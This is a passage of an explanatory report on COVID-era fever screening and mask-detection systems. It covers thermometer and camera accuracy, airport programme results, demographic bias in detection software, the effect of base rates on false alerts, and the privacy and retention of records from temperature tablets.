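| Device and setting | Sensitivity and specificity for fever | Infected people stopped (of 50) | Uninfected people stopped | Positive predictive value |
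|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld thermometer | 0.69 and 0.97 | 15 | 298 | 5% |
| Thermal camera, hottest point of the face | 0.88 and 0.89 | 21 | 1,095 | 2% |
| Hospital's thermometer, lowest cutoff | 0.98 and 0.25 | 42 | 7,413 | 0.6% |
| Perfect fever detector | 1 and 1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

The lowest cutoff stops 42 of the 50 infected people, but 22 of them have no fever and are stopped only because the device stops three-quarters of everybody. A guard who turned away three in four visitors at random would stop about 37 of the 50. Raising the cutoff stops fewer people but misses more fevers. In the FDA's trial, a thermometer that read 0.9 °C low, which has the same effect as a higher cutoff, missed every fever.

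The example's assumption that 40% of infected visitors have a fever is on the high side. If only 20% do, the guard stops 8 of the 50 infected visitors, or 16%. Bioy (2020) gave a similar figure in a French law journal article, *Caméras thermiques et surveillance sanitaire, quel régime ?*, writing that temperature checks would detect fewer than 20% of contagious people. Bioy gave the figure while summarising the Haut Conseil's opinion, but the opinion contains no such estimate. Its closest figure comes from a model of airport screening, which predicted that 46% of infected travellers would get through.

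### Results at airports

Real airport programmes missed far more than that model predicted. The United States ran one of the largest, which staff of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) described in *Risk Assessment and Management of COVID-19 Among Travelers* (Dollard, Griffin and colleagues, 2020). From January to September 2020, border officers identified travellers who had been in certain countries in the previous 14 days. Screeners looked for signs of illness, took each traveller's temperature with a handheld infrared thermometer and asked about symptoms and contact with COVID-19 patients. They sent anyone who raised concern to a medical officer, who could refer the traveller to a hospital.

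The programme screened 766,044 people at 15 airports. Medical officers assessed 298 of them, hospitals and clinics examined 40, and 35 were tested for the virus. Nine tested positive, or about one in every 85,000 travellers screened.

The thermometers accounted for only part of that small yield. Screeners measured a temperature of 38 °C or more in 48 travellers with symptoms, five of whom tested positive. But eight of the nine infected travellers had told screeners they had felt feverish in the previous day, so the thermometer could have been the only evidence of fever in at most one case. This count favours the questionnaire, which can find only people who answer honestly, but it suggests that measuring temperatures added little to asking about fever.

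Nobody knows how many infected travellers the programme missed. Its count of nine infected travellers is probably too low, because medical officers did not refer everyone with symptoms and most of the people they assessed were never tested. Airlines and health authorities identified 14 more infected travellers by other means. Khaksari and colleagues list the programme's sensitivity as 39%, or nine of the 23 known cases. The true figure is almost certainly much lower, because nobody tested the hundreds of thousands of travellers whom the screeners let through.

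The screening was also expensive. The CDC paid the Department of Homeland Security about $57 million, and about 750 screeners worked at the airports on the busiest day. The payment alone comes to more than $6 million for each infection found. The money also paid for services unrelated to temperature, such as health advice for every traveller and contact details that the CDC passed to the states for about 68% of them. Dollard and colleagues concluded that symptom screening does not work for finding cases, and the government ended the programme on 14 September 2020.

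Earlier outbreaks and other countries produced similar results. The table takes most of its figures from the review by Khaksari and colleagues:

| Airports in | Disease | Travellers screened | Travellers flagged | Infected travellers found | Infected travellers found another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2009 | H1N1 influenza | 625,147 | 5,845 | 3 | 45 |
| Japan, 2009 | H1N1 influenza | 471,733 | 805 | 10 | 141 |
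| Taiwan, 2010 | Dengue | 14,837,391 | 12,553 | 126 | 175 |
| Indonesia, 2015 | MERS | 28,197 | 15 | 0 | Not reported |
| India, 2020 | COVID-19 | 1,587,034 | 151 | 0 | Not reported |
| United States, 2020 | COVID-19 | 766,044 | 298 | 9 | 14 |

In one study of COVID-19 in several countries, screening detected 14 of 271 infected travellers, or about 5%. Screening detected about the same proportion of travellers with H1N1 influenza in Australia and Japan.

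Taiwan's screening programme for dengue, a mosquito-borne disease, is the strongest evidence in favour of fever screening at airports. In most years it caught 40 to 50% of the known imported cases. Dengue usually causes a high fever, so temperature is a better sign of it than of COVID-19. Even so, the programme flagged about 100 people for each dengue patient it found.

Fever-reducing drugs account for some missed infections. Researchers studied nine passengers with confirmed H1N1 influenza who arrived at Tokyo's Narita airport in 2009. The thermal scanners had detected two of them, and five of the nine had taken a fever-reducing drug, according to the Haut Conseil's summary of the study. Passengers may take such drugs to avoid detection, as Dollard and colleagues suggest, or because they feel unwell before a long flight.

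### Results in hospitals and workplaces

Fever screening looks better in hospitals than in offices because a good share of the people who come to a hospital are ill. This raises the test's positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really have a fever. Perpetuini and colleagues cite one hospital programme in which a thermal camera detected 70% of fevers and cleared 92% of people without one, with a positive predictive value of 42%. The value was 87% in another hospital programme, but only 16% in a third study, which used a less specific camera. The share of flagged people with a particular infection would be lower than the share with a fever.

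The same review describes a study of two nursing homes in which researchers looked for the skin temperature that best separated people with COVID-19 from the rest. The best cutoff was 38 °C, but they concluded that temperature alone was not enough to identify the infection. Staff at a hospital in Taiwan found that a single reading on arrival was unreliable, and that a second reading ten minutes later, after people had adjusted to the indoor air, was better at identifying those with a fever. Another group concluded that forehead readings at a building's entrance were unsuitable for detecting infectious disease, at least when it was cold outside.

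Shops, offices and factories bought many of the devices, but there is much less evidence on how many infected people they caught there than at airports. Offices are easier to reason about in one respect, because the same people come back every day. If errors fell at random, a thermometer with a specificity of 97% would stop a healthy employee about seven times in a year of 230 working days. But a person whose skin is warm for a lasting reason can trigger the alarm every morning, while colleagues pass all year.

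### Who was wrongly stopped, and what happened next

People without COVID-19 can set off an alarm because their skin is warm, even if they have no fever. Usually they have come in from the sun or walked quickly to work. A hot flush during the menopause could have the same effect, since it sends warm blood to the face. The accuracy studies provide little evidence on hot flushes, because nearly all the volunteers in the FDA's camera study were under 30.

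Others have a raised temperature for reasons other than the virus. Khaksari and colleagues list pregnancy, hormone treatment, serious injury and other medical conditions. Checking with a second thermometer clears someone who has been in the sun, but people in this group still have a high reading and have to explain their health to a guard or go home. Other infections can also cause false alarms. At Freetown airport in Sierra Leone, screeners looking for Ebola checked 166,242 travellers between 2014 and 2016 and picked out ten, none of whom had it. Five had malaria and five had nose or throat infections. They may have benefited from learning that they were ill, but the screening missed two people with Ebola.

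Studies of screening programmes usually count flags and infections, and seldom record how a false alarm affected the person who set it off. One of the clearer accounts comes from a ruling by France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État's *Ordonnance du 26 juin 2020* (2020). In spring 2020 Lisses, a town south of Paris, put a fixed thermal camera in a municipal building and gave its employees portable ones for use in schools. The employees measured pupils, teachers and other staff at the start of the school day and again during it. According to the ruling, after an abnormal reading the town asked adults to leave work and immediately phoned pupils' parents to come and take their children home. The ruling does not mention a second measurement with a better thermometer, how many people the town sent home, or whether any of them were ill.

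In Lisses's municipal building, a visitor who stood on a marked square 1.5 metres from the fixed camera saw a green or red square appear on a wall screen, according to the lower court's decision, the Tribunal administratif de Versailles' *Ordonnance du 22 mai 2020* (2020). People nearby could presumably see the result too. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, the civil liberties group that brought the case, alleged that the town kept out anyone above 37.5 °C. Both courts found that people could walk around the camera and enter without a reading, so the display affected only those who chose to be measured.

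Other operators handled alarms more discreetly. The Las Vegas hotels described earlier planned to repeat the reading in a private area, and Canadian airports in 2003 had a nurse examine everyone they flagged. These arrangements reduce the harm of a false alarm, but they require trained staff and a spare room, which a shop with a tablet at the door may not have.

The Haut Conseil also warned that employees who refused the check could face discipline or even dismissal, and that other people who refused could be prevented from visiting a relative in prison or a care home, or from buying essential goods. It expected stigma as well, since onlookers might suspect a person turned away at the door of hiding an infection. It made these predictions before most French buildings had reopened. Refusal soon had consequences for air travellers, because a French decree of May 2020 allowed airlines to deny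 boarding to passengers who would not have their temperature taken, as Bioy notes.

Workers without paid sick leave could also lose a day's pay if they were sent home. Infected workers face the same loss, which gives them a reason to take paracetamol before a shift. Paying workers for days they are sent home weakens that incentive and makes false alarms less harmful.

### The case for screening anyway

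In spring 2020, tests for the virus were scarce and slow, while a thermometer gave a reading in seconds. In the worked example, a guard with a good handheld model keeps out 29% of the infected visitors. Those visitors may account for a larger share of the risk, because many people with a fever are near the start of their illness, when they tend to carry the most virus. Screening did not have to stop every infected person, because masks, distance and ventilation could reduce the risk from those it missed. EU institutions made this argument when they returned to their offices, and the EDPS recorded that they had adopted temperature checks to complement other measures.

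Screening might also work by deterrence, because people who expect a temperature check may stay at home when they feel ill. Dollard and colleagues thought that screening and travel restrictions together might have discouraged people with symptoms from flying to the United States. Screeners in the US programme recorded only 48 measured fevers among travellers with symptoms, about one for every 16,000 people screened. People with a fever may have stayed at home, taken paracetamol or passed a thermometer that read low, and the data cannot separate these explanations. Comparing similar buildings with and without checks could have separated them.

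A study of 35 countries during the 2009 influenza pandemic, which Khaksari and colleagues cite, found that screening travellers on entry might delay local spread by one to two weeks. Such a delay could give a country time to prepare hospitals, but it would be much less useful to a shop in a city where the virus was already circulating.

The main argument against screening as an extra layer is that it may weaken the others. The Haut Conseil called temperature checks falsely reassuring because people who pass one may believe that they and everyone around them are healthy. It did not measure this effect, but a rough calculation shows how large it would have to be to cancel the benefit of screening. Suppose that the number of infections in a building depends on how many infected people enter and how many others each of them infects. In the worked example, the check reduces the number of infected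 people who enter from 50 to 35. The benefit would disappear if people relaxed enough for each infected visitor to infect 42% more others. If only 20% of infected visitors had a fever, a 19% increase would be enough. Whether people relaxed that much is unknown, and this probably varied with how strictly a building enforced masks and distance.

Screening can also create risks. Dollard and colleagues warn that travellers may have to wait in crowded, enclosed spaces while staff collect their details, and a queue for a thermometer in a small lobby poses the same problem. Standing further away does not help the guard much. When Hussain and colleagues moved their thermometer back to about 1.8 metres, it measured a spot 15 cm across, too wide for a forehead, and they rejected the readings.

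Temperature checks at home could achieve much of the same benefit. The Haut Conseil advised against checks at entrances in every setting the ministry had asked about, and recommended that people take their own temperature before going out whenever they felt feverish or had other symptoms. A check at home can keep a sick person off the bus as well as out of the office, avoids a queue and gives the employer no health data. It depends on people being honest and able to afford a day at home, but a check at the door also depends on honesty because paracetamol can hide a fever.

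Testing detects the virus itself, so it can find infected people who have no fever. From June 2020, Alaska required arriving travellers either to take a molecular test or to quarantine for 14 days. According to *Airport Traveler Testing Program for SARS-CoV-2*, 386,435 people arrived by air over the next five months, and 48% chose to take a test in the 72 hours before arrival. Testing before arrival was practical for a planned journey but not for a visit to a supermarket, which is why shops kept using thermometers at their doors for longer than the evidence justified. In June 2026, Wnuk-Scardaccione and Bilski still considered contactless measurement the main advantage of thermal cameras in public places, but they also found that many of the large programmes at airports and public venues had run without calibration or a validated threshold.

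## How mask detection works and how often it is wrong

Masks are easier to check for than fevers because they are visible. Mask detection software can still miss a face, label a masked face as unmasked, or label an unmasked face as masked. How much each error matters depends on whether the operator wants to count mask wearers or get alerts about individual people.

### From a video frame to a label

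The software does its work in either one step or two. The two-step version is easier to follow. Sommana, Watchareeruetai and colleagues (2021), in *Development of a face mask detection pipeline for mask-wearing monitoring*, describe one that a Bangkok company and a medical faculty built for use with public CCTV. It handles each frame of video like this:

1. Find the faces. A neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, searches the frame at three sizes and draws a box around anything that scores at least 0.8 as a face. Where two boxes overlap by more than half, the software drops the weaker one so that the same face does not count twice.
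2. Crop and align. The network also marks the centres of the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software uses these five points to straighten the face and cut it out as a small square picture.
3. Classify. A second network estimates the probability that the face is wearing a mask. The software records a mask if the probability is 0.95 or higher, and no mask otherwise.

With that last setting, a face with a 0.90 probability of a mask counts as bare. This suits an operator who wants to catch every bare face, but it causes more false alerts about people wearing masks.

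In a one-step system, a single network finds the faces and labels them at the same time. Zullich and Santacatterina (2023), in *Assessing Fairness in Open-Source Face Mask Detection Algorithms*, describe these systems as faster but usually less accurate than two-step systems. Ding, Li and Yastremsky (2021), in *Real-time Face Mask Detection in Video Data*, built one of each kind, and the one-step system processed 52 frames a second while the two-step system processed 6. Sommana and colleagues preferred two steps because the face finder could then learn from a large collection of ordinary faces, and only the classifier needed pictures of masks, which were scarce.

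Developers also have to decide how to classify a badly worn mask. Sommana and colleagues counted a mask that left the nose exposed as no mask. *Multiclass Mask Classification with a New Convolutional Neural Model* describes a device that lights a green lamp for a mask over the nose, mouth and chin, a yellow one if the nose is showing, and a red one if the mask covers only the chin or is missing. A visitor whose nose is showing could therefore count as unmasked under the first system but get a yellow light from the second.

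Badly worn masks are the hardest category to recognise. The system in *Hybrid Deep Feature Generation for Appropriate Face Mask Use Detection* made no errors when it only had to separate masked from bare faces, but its accuracy fell to about 96% when it also had to identify badly worn masks. The dataset had only 2,075 images, so the perfect score is probably due in part to the test being small and easy.

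### Following a person across frames

A person who walks past a camera appears in many frames, and counting every appearance would give slow walkers more weight than fast ones. Tracking software therefore matches each detected person or mask from one frame to the next and gives all the matches one identity. The system in *Holistic Interpretation of Public Scenes Using Computer Vision and Temporal Graphs* (2021) tracks people and masks separately. If a person drops out of view for a few frames, it fills the gap, because the person is presumably still there. It doesn't fill gaps in the track of a mask, since the wearer may have taken the mask off.

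Tracking also introduces errors. *An Autonomous Approach to Measure Social Distances and Hygienic Practices* (2020) reports a test on a half-hour video of 53 people in a public open space. False detections created extra identities, but most lasted only a moment, so the researchers deleted any track shorter than four frames. After that, the count of people was still off by about 7%.

Tracking can also make the labels more accurate, depending on how the software combines the frames. Suppose it mislabels a masked face in 5% of frames and the errors are independent. A system that raises an alert if any one of five frames is labelled unmasked will wrongly flag 23% of mask wearers, while one that takes a majority vote will flag about 0.1%. Real errors are less independent, because the software is likely to mislabel a mask in an unusual colour in every frame.

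### Training pictures

Few collections of masked faces existed before the pandemic, according to the survey *Deep learning techniques for detecting and recognizing face masks*. One of the main collections, MAFA, held 30,811 images from the internet. Kantarcı, Ofli and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bias-Aware Face Mask Detection Dataset* that most of these images came from Asian countries where masks were already common. Developers often combined MAFA with WIDER Face, a general collection of faces that were mostly white and mostly unmasked. Kantarcı and colleagues warn that software trained on both might learn to associate masks with race.

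Some labels were also wrong, partly because MAFA includes faces hidden by any object. Sommana and colleagues checked a test set of 5,082 faces drawn from MAFA and WIDER Face and relabeled or removed 89 of them. They changed 82 from "mask" to "no mask", because the label was wrong or the person was wearing something other than a medical or pollution mask. Software trained on such labels may accept a scarf or a hand over the mouth as a mask.

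Other developers digitally added masks to ordinary photographs of faces. To make MaskedFace-Net, a collection of 133,783 images, its developers located the features of each face and fitted a picture of a mask over the mouth. This method is cheap, and the developer knows the correct label for every picture. But Kantarcı and colleagues consider digitally added masks different enough from real ones to cause problems in training.

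Software that draws masks onto photographs also has to find the face first. Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee (2024), in *Mask-up*, used a popular tool of this kind, and it failed on about 4% of one set of celebrity pictures and 28% of a more varied set. Training collections made this way can therefore leave out difficult photographs.

Very high accuracy figures often come from tests on faces with masks added to the photographs digitally. The device with the three lamps scored 99.69% on MaskedFace-Net, and Ding and colleagues' two-step system scored 99.97% on a synthetic set. Their one-step system scored 89 out of 100 on real photographs, but on a stricter measure that also counted whether it found the faces.

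### Accuracy on unfamiliar pictures and street video

Kantarcı and colleagues measured how much accuracy depends on the training images. They gathered 6,264 images from Twitter searches in 56 countries and compared them with a corrected combination of the MAFA and WIDER Face datasets. They used mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and accounts for missed faces, wrong labels and boxes drawn where there is no face.

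The model trained on the combination scored 92.2 on other pictures from that combination and 72.9 on the Twitter pictures. The same model scored 86.9 on Twitter pictures when it was also trained on them. So about 14 of the 19 points lost came from training on different pictures, and the rest from the Twitter pictures being harder. The researchers were testing their own data set and so had an interest in the result, but RetinaFace, a face detector developed by others, dropped even further, from 91.9 to 60.2.

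Surveillance video is harder still because the faces are small. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of Detection-based and Regression-based Approaches for Estimating Mask-Wearing Ratio*, took 18,088 frames from 17 street videos filmed in Japan before and during the pandemic. They marked 581,108 faces by hand, and for about 6% of them they could not tell whether the person was wearing a mask. They then adapted RetinaFace to label masks and scored it by the size of the face in the picture:

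| Size of the face | Average precision, masked faces | Average precision, bare faces |
|---|---|---|
| More than 32 pixels | 86.5 | 91.2 |
| 16 to 32 pixels | 69.3 | 77.1 |
| 8 to 16 pixels | 28.2 | 31.7 |

A new installation would probably be less accurate than these results suggest. The training and test frames seem to come from the same 17 videos, and the researchers did not mark faces that were more than half hidden, which are common in a crowd. Accuracy also falls in poor light and when several people are in view. *Detection of a facemask in real-time using deep learning methods* (Brownlee, 2024) reports 99% accuracy for one person in daylight in front of a webcam, and 74% for several people at night.

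Zullich and Santacatterina tested mask detection software that other people could download and use. They found more than 150 publications on mask detection, but only 15 claimed to offer open code, and only five of those worked without further development. They added one popular program from outside the scientific literature. This table shows how the six programs performed on 695 faces from the Twitter collection. The last two columns cover only the faces that each program detected.

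| Program | Faces found | Masked faces labelled correctly | Bare faces labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHF | 95% | 83% | 98% |
| MOXA | 84% | 99% | 84% |
| Maskd | 59% | 98% | 88% |
| FMD | 51% | 97% | 93% |
| MYTR | 15% | 70% | 100% |
| waittim | Almost none | – | – |

Zullich and Santacatterina also ran the programs on FairFace, a collection of 10,954 portraits of people without masks. FMD and Maskd placed faces outside the picture. MYTR found nearly every face but labelled 78% of them as masked. MOXA labelled 99% of the bare faces correctly, compared with 84% in the Twitter pictures, so accuracy in one setting did not guarantee accuracy in another. They concluded that none of the programs should run without human supervision.

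Commercial products may do better, but there is little public evidence either way. IPVM's *Avigilon Face Mask Detection Tested* covers one camera maker's product and is available only to subscribers. There is a lack of independent field tests that compare an installed system's results with what people arriving at a building are wearing.

Manufacturers acknowledge some limits. *Optimizing face and mask detection accuracy*, a camera manual on ManualsLib, tells installers to mount the camera head on with a clear view of the face, but many security cameras look down from a ceiling. *Mask Detection*, a page from the camera maker ACTi, warns that the software typically does not support beige, pink or brown masks because they can look like skin.

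### Skin colour, age and sex

Software that misses some groups more often than others will undercount them. In an alert system, a person the camera misses triggers no alert, but a door that opens only when the software detects a mask would stay shut for that person.

The best evidence on how well software finds faces comes from tests with altered photographs. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) made 75 altered copies of each of 66,662 photographs, adding blur, snow, digital noise and other faults. They counted an error when a service from Amazon, Microsoft or Google found a different number of faces in the copy than in the original. In the examples they highlight, errors were about 25% more common for the two oldest age groups than for the two youngest, and about 25% more common for people with darker skin than for people with lighter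 skin. Errors were also about 20% more common for men than for women, and 60% more common for dimly lit people than for brightly lit ones.

The follow-up, *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022), added three academic detectors. All six systems did worse on darker skin, and the commercial services were no fairer than the academic ones. Older people again did worse than middle-aged people, while the difference by skin colour disappeared in dim light. Both studies treated each system's result on the original photograph as correct, so they measure how easily a poor image disrupts detection, not how many faces the software misses in a good one. Neither study looked at masks. *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* (Mittal, Thakral and colleagues, 2022) tested four detectors on photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the faces. It also found large differences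 by gender and skin tone, along with effects from factors other than demographics.

Zullich and Santacatterina looked for the same differences in mask detection. Four of the five working programs found a smaller share of the dark-skinned than of the light-skinned faces in the Twitter pictures, by 2 to 8 percentage points, though the gap was statistically significant for only two of them. The problem was clearest in RHF, which found 76% of Black people's faces in the FairFace portraits and about 86% of everyone else's. In the same portraits it found 93% of children under three but only 79% of people in their sixties. It also missed more men than women in both collections. Dooley and colleagues found the same weaknesses by skin colour, age and sex in general face detectors.

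RHF's labels were also less accurate for people with dark skin. Among the masked faces it found, it correctly labelled 87% of those with light skin and 74% of those with dark skin, so it was about twice as likely to mark a masked person as bare-faced if they had dark skin. The other programs' labels showed no clear difference in accuracy by skin colour. MYTR labelled masked women correctly far less often than masked men, but it had found only 50 masked faces, too few for a firm conclusion.

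The results give little support to the worry that software learns to associate masks with Asian faces, which would make it label bare East Asian faces as masked more often than bare white ones. MOXA correctly labelled 99.4% of bare East Asian faces and 99.1% of bare white faces, and RHF correctly labelled 100% and 99.8%. But MOXA was not trained on the MAFA and WIDER Face pair, so the test does not rule out the problem in programs that were. Zullich and Santacatterina judged that only RHF showed repeated severe bias, though they had fewer than 140 bare faces per program in the Twitter set to test the labels on.

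Recognising a person who is wearing a mask is a separate task from detecting the mask, so errors in recognition don't show how often mask detection is wrong. Security Magazine reported that in 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested how well algorithms match a masked face to a photograph of the same person without a mask. Jaiswal and colleagues tested 13 face recognition systems on pictures with drawn masks and found eight of them highly inaccurate, with worse results for people who were not white.

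### Counting and enforcement

Some operators only counted, as in the Paris Metro trial, and a count can be useful even if many individual labels are wrong. Suppose that 90% of the people in a station wear masks, and that the software labels 95% of masked faces and 90% of bare faces correctly. The condition here is wearing a mask, so the sensitivity is 0.95 and the specificity is 0.90. The share of people the software reports as masked is

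observed = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.865

The report of 86.5% is 3.5 points too low. An operator who knows the two error rates can work back to the true share:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.765 / 0.85 = 0.90

The uncorrected count still shows whether mask wearing is rising or falling. If mask wearing rose from 80% to 90%, the reported share would rise from 78% to 86.5%.

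Missing some faces also distorts the estimated share of mask wearers less if the software misses masked and bare faces about equally often. In the Japanese street videos, its count of bare faces was off by about 11 per frame on average, when a typical test frame contained about 26, but the correlation between the estimated and true share of mask wearers was still 0.94. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a faster method that estimates the number of faces in a crowd without locating each one. It counted people well but could not reliably tell masked from bare faces, and in one video it estimated the share of mask wearers at 54% when the true share was 98%.

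The correction works only if the error rates hold at the camera's location. Before the pandemic, when few people in the videos wore masks, the better method's estimates were never more than one percentage point too high, which suggests a specificity of about 99%. In Tokorozawa in June 2020, the true share of people wearing masks was 98% and the estimate was 91%, which implies a sensitivity of about 93%. In Saitama three months earlier, the estimate was 64%. Correcting it with these rates gives 68%, but the true share was 76%. An operator would therefore need to have staff label a sample of faces from each camera, and repeat this when the light or the crowd changes.

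No such formula can repair an alert, because it applies to one person. If 10,000 people pass the system with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 9,000 of them masked, it raises 1,350 alerts. Of these, 900 concern people without a mask and 450 concern people wearing one, so a third of the alerts are wrong. It also misses 100 people without masks. The share of wrong alerts depends heavily on how many people follow the rule:

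| People wearing masks | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 5% |
| 90% | 900 | 450 | 33% |
| 99% | 90 | 495 | 85% |

Enforcement therefore becomes less fair to the people stopped as more visitors wear masks, even though the software has not changed. Error rates that differ by skin tone add to the unfairness. At the rates Zullich and Santacatterina found for RHF, 1,000 masked visitors with dark skin would trigger about 260 false alerts and 1,000 with light skin about 130. If the software were used only to count mask wearers, the same difference would lower the reported share by a few points and harm nobody directly.

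A false mask alert is much easier to correct than a false fever alert, because a guard can see the mask. A system that plays a spoken reminder also does little harm when it is wrong. The risk is greatest at a door controlled only by a temperature tablet, where a person whose beige mask goes undetected may have to find a member of staff to get in.

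## Linking the check to a person, and what happened to the records

An unrecorded false alarm at the door delays a visitor by a few minutes, but if the operator stores the reading with a face or a name, an employer, a supplier or a police officer can look it up months later. How much an operator stored depended on its own choices, the product it had bought and the default settings the installer had left unchanged.

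### What four designs hold at the end of the day

The fixed camera in Lisses displayed its results but did not store them. Afterwards, the only way to find out who had set off its red square would have been to ask people who had been nearby.

Even when a thermal camera does not record, the guard watching it can make a record by hand. Musashino, a city in western Tokyo, lent thermal cameras to its own buildings and events and set rules for their use in its *サーモグラフィーカメラ運用ガイドライン* (2020). Staff had to tell visitors in advance that a high reading could keep them out, and to limit the alarm's light and sound to protect privacy. They rechecked anyone at or above 37.5 °C with a more accurate thermometer before refusing entry. In case someone asked later, they also noted the date and time, the reading and what they had done, but not the visitor's name.

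The notes covered everyone the camera flagged, including people the second thermometer cleared. If a camera clears 97% of people without a fever, about 30 of every 1,000 such visitors end up in the notes, and the other 970 are not recorded. The notes therefore have far fewer entries than a full log, but every entry is about someone's health.

One temperature tablet from the Japanese supplier Solid Camera stores its temperature log and photos of registered faces on a removable SD card, according to the company's *TMT-05S SDカードフォーマット・本体工場出荷時リセットの手順* (2023). Without a card, the tablet logs no temperatures and cannot register a face. A visitor looking at the tablet therefore could not tell whether a shop was keeping a complete log or none at all.

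Before a terminal with face recognition can recognise anyone, the operator must enrol each employee or pupil with a photo. The software turns the photo into a template and adds each later entry to that person's record. The template is sensitive even without a name attached. In Japan, it counts as personal information on its own if it is precise enough to identify one person, according to *講演「犯罪予防や安全確保のための顔識別機能付きカメラシステムを利用する際の留意点」に関連していただいた主なご質問と回答* (2023), a set of answers from JIPDEC, which runs Japan's main privacy certification scheme.

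| Design | Held at the end of the day | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Display without memory | Nothing | Nobody |
| Thermal camera watched by a guard, no recording | At most, a note on each flagged person | The venue and the guard's employer |
| Temperature tablet with a log | Face image, temperature, mask status and time for each visitor | The venue, whoever maintains the tablet, and anyone who later acquires the storage card |
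| Terminal with face recognition | The same, with names, templates and attendance | All of the above, the personnel or school office, and the cloud host if there is one |

### How long the records lasted

Unless an operator sets a limit, how long a record lasts depends on the size of the storage. If a tablet saves a 50-kilobyte photo with each reading and 500 people pass it every day, it uses 25 megabytes a day and takes about three and a half years to fill a 32-gigabyte card. Such a tablet, installed in October 2020 with its settings left unchanged, would still have held the first visitor's photo in spring 2024.

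By default, Solid Camera's tablet began logging once it had a card, whereas ID Wholesaler's kiosk saved no pictures of strangers. Some operators deliberately kept records for a long time, and one European airport programme kept passengers' health questionnaires for five years.

JIPDEC told Japanese businesses that taking an identifiable image counts as collecting personal information, even if the software deletes the image straight after analysing it. This seems right, because visitors cannot check that the image was deleted. The same point applies to mask counters, which need an image of the whole face for a fraction of a second, even though the resulting count identifies nobody.

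In Japan, official guidance came after the equipment. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and METI, the economy ministry, jointly published the main document, *民間事業者によるカメラ画像を利活用した公共目的の取組における配慮事項*, in March 2021. It covers cameras that measure crowding, count masks or take temperatures at an entrance. METI explained that businesses had been unsure whether an earlier guide to commercial cameras applied to infection control. In December 2021, *SoK*, a survey by Fujimura, Magata and colleagues (2021) of temperature sensing in places such as shops and stations, still found that working rules on privacy were not well established on site, because the devices had spread so quickly.

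### Who could read them

At a small shop, probably only the owner and the guard look at the log. A large employer may use a guard firm, an installer who keeps the administrator's password, a vendor who repairs the tablet remotely and a company that hosts the data. Each adds people who could read the log, though visitors usually see only the screen.

Sharing face templates between companies gives even more people access to them. JIPDEC answered a question about shops that want to pool templates after repeated thefts by the same person. It said businesses could not lightly share such data across the whole country or an entire region, even within one industry. The same caution would apply to an employer or landlord who wanted to pool templates first collected at a fever terminal.

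The police can ask for any entry records that a venue has kept. The best evidence comes from check-in systems, which had no thermal cameras but also recorded who had entered which building and when. Singapore's government had promised to use data from TraceTogether, its contact-tracing app and token, only to trace infections. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations, and parliament then restricted this to serious crimes. Police in Western Australia obtained records from SafeWA, an app with which people checked in at shops and restaurants, and the state passed a law in June 2021 to stop them. In both places the original promise failed because the general powers of the police still applied to the records.

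### What a series of entries reveals

One log entry records when a person was at a door, with a temperature reading that may well be wrong. A year of entries shows when that person usually arrives, which days they stay away and whom they arrive with. An employee who comes in late every second Tuesday may have a standing medical appointment. If an employee is refused entry at 38.4 °C and then stays away for ten days, it looks like COVID-19, even if they never mentioned it.

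Badge records can link a temperature log to people even if the log contains no names. If only one person swiped a badge at 8:47, the face and temperature that the tablet logged at 8:47 are theirs. Anyone with both sets of records can repeat the comparison for the whole staff.

Temperatures also become more informative as they accumulate, because random errors average out. Body temperature rises by roughly 0.3 °C after ovulation and stays up until the next period. Suppose a tablet's readings of one employee scatter from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C, and she works ten days in each half of her cycle. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

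0.4 × √(2/10) = 0.18 °C

which is too large for one cycle to show the rise reliably. After six cycles there are 60 readings in each half. The standard error falls to 0.4 × √(2/60) = 0.07 °C, and the rise is about four times as large. Half a year of door readings could in principle show whether her cycle was regular, and perhaps when it stopped.

This example assumes favorable conditions. Skin temperature follows core temperature only loosely, and an analyst would have to work out the timing of the cycle from the same data. The compensation algorithms described earlier would also shrink the difference. A tablet that always displayed a normal temperature would erase it, but would still log every arrival to the second. Temperature was often the least reliable part of the log, while the times and faces were accurate, so a device that failed to detect fevers could still record attendance well.

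### Tablets that changed hands

Japan moved COVID-19 into the same legal category as seasonal influenza on 8 May 2023, which left many businesses with screening tablets they no longer needed. In instructions for wiping the tablets, dated 24 May, Solid Camera tells owners to remove or format the SD card before giving a tablet to anyone else.

An owner cannot do either from the tablet's own screen. The procedure runs as follows:

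1. Connect a Windows computer to the same router as the tablet.
2. Find the tablet's network address in its menu and open that address in Internet Explorer.
3. Log in, open the storage settings and choose to eject or format the card.
4. To remove the card, unscrew a cover on the side with the supplied tool.
5. Reset the tablet to its factory settings, because formatting deletes the log and the registered faces but leaves the settings in place.

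Microsoft had retired Internet Explorer the year before. The factory reset is available on the tablet's screen, unlike formatting, so a hurried owner was likely to find it first. The reset restores the default settings but leaves the photos on the card, so an owner who stopped there could easily believe the tablet was empty.

Other models needed other procedures. Solid Camera tells owners of the TMT-01S and TMT-03S to erase the data through a browser or the company's own computer program. Between July and December 2020, the equipment supplier AS ONE made 12 revisions to its manual for a terminal that combined a thermal camera with face recognition, according to the revision history in *サーマルカメラ 顔認証 取扱説明書* (2020). Three of the revisions changed or added to the instructions for resetting the device, so a buyer following the first edition could have used an outdated method.

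On 13 September 2023 Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission issued a public warning about thermal cameras, *サーマルカメラの使用等に関する注意喚起について* (2023). It drafted one notice on the duties of organisations that use the cameras and another for firms that make or sell them. Covering both groups made sense because the user decides whether to wipe a tablet, and the manufacturer's design determines whether that takes one button or a computer, a cable and a screwdriver. The warning was still on the commission's website in April 2026.

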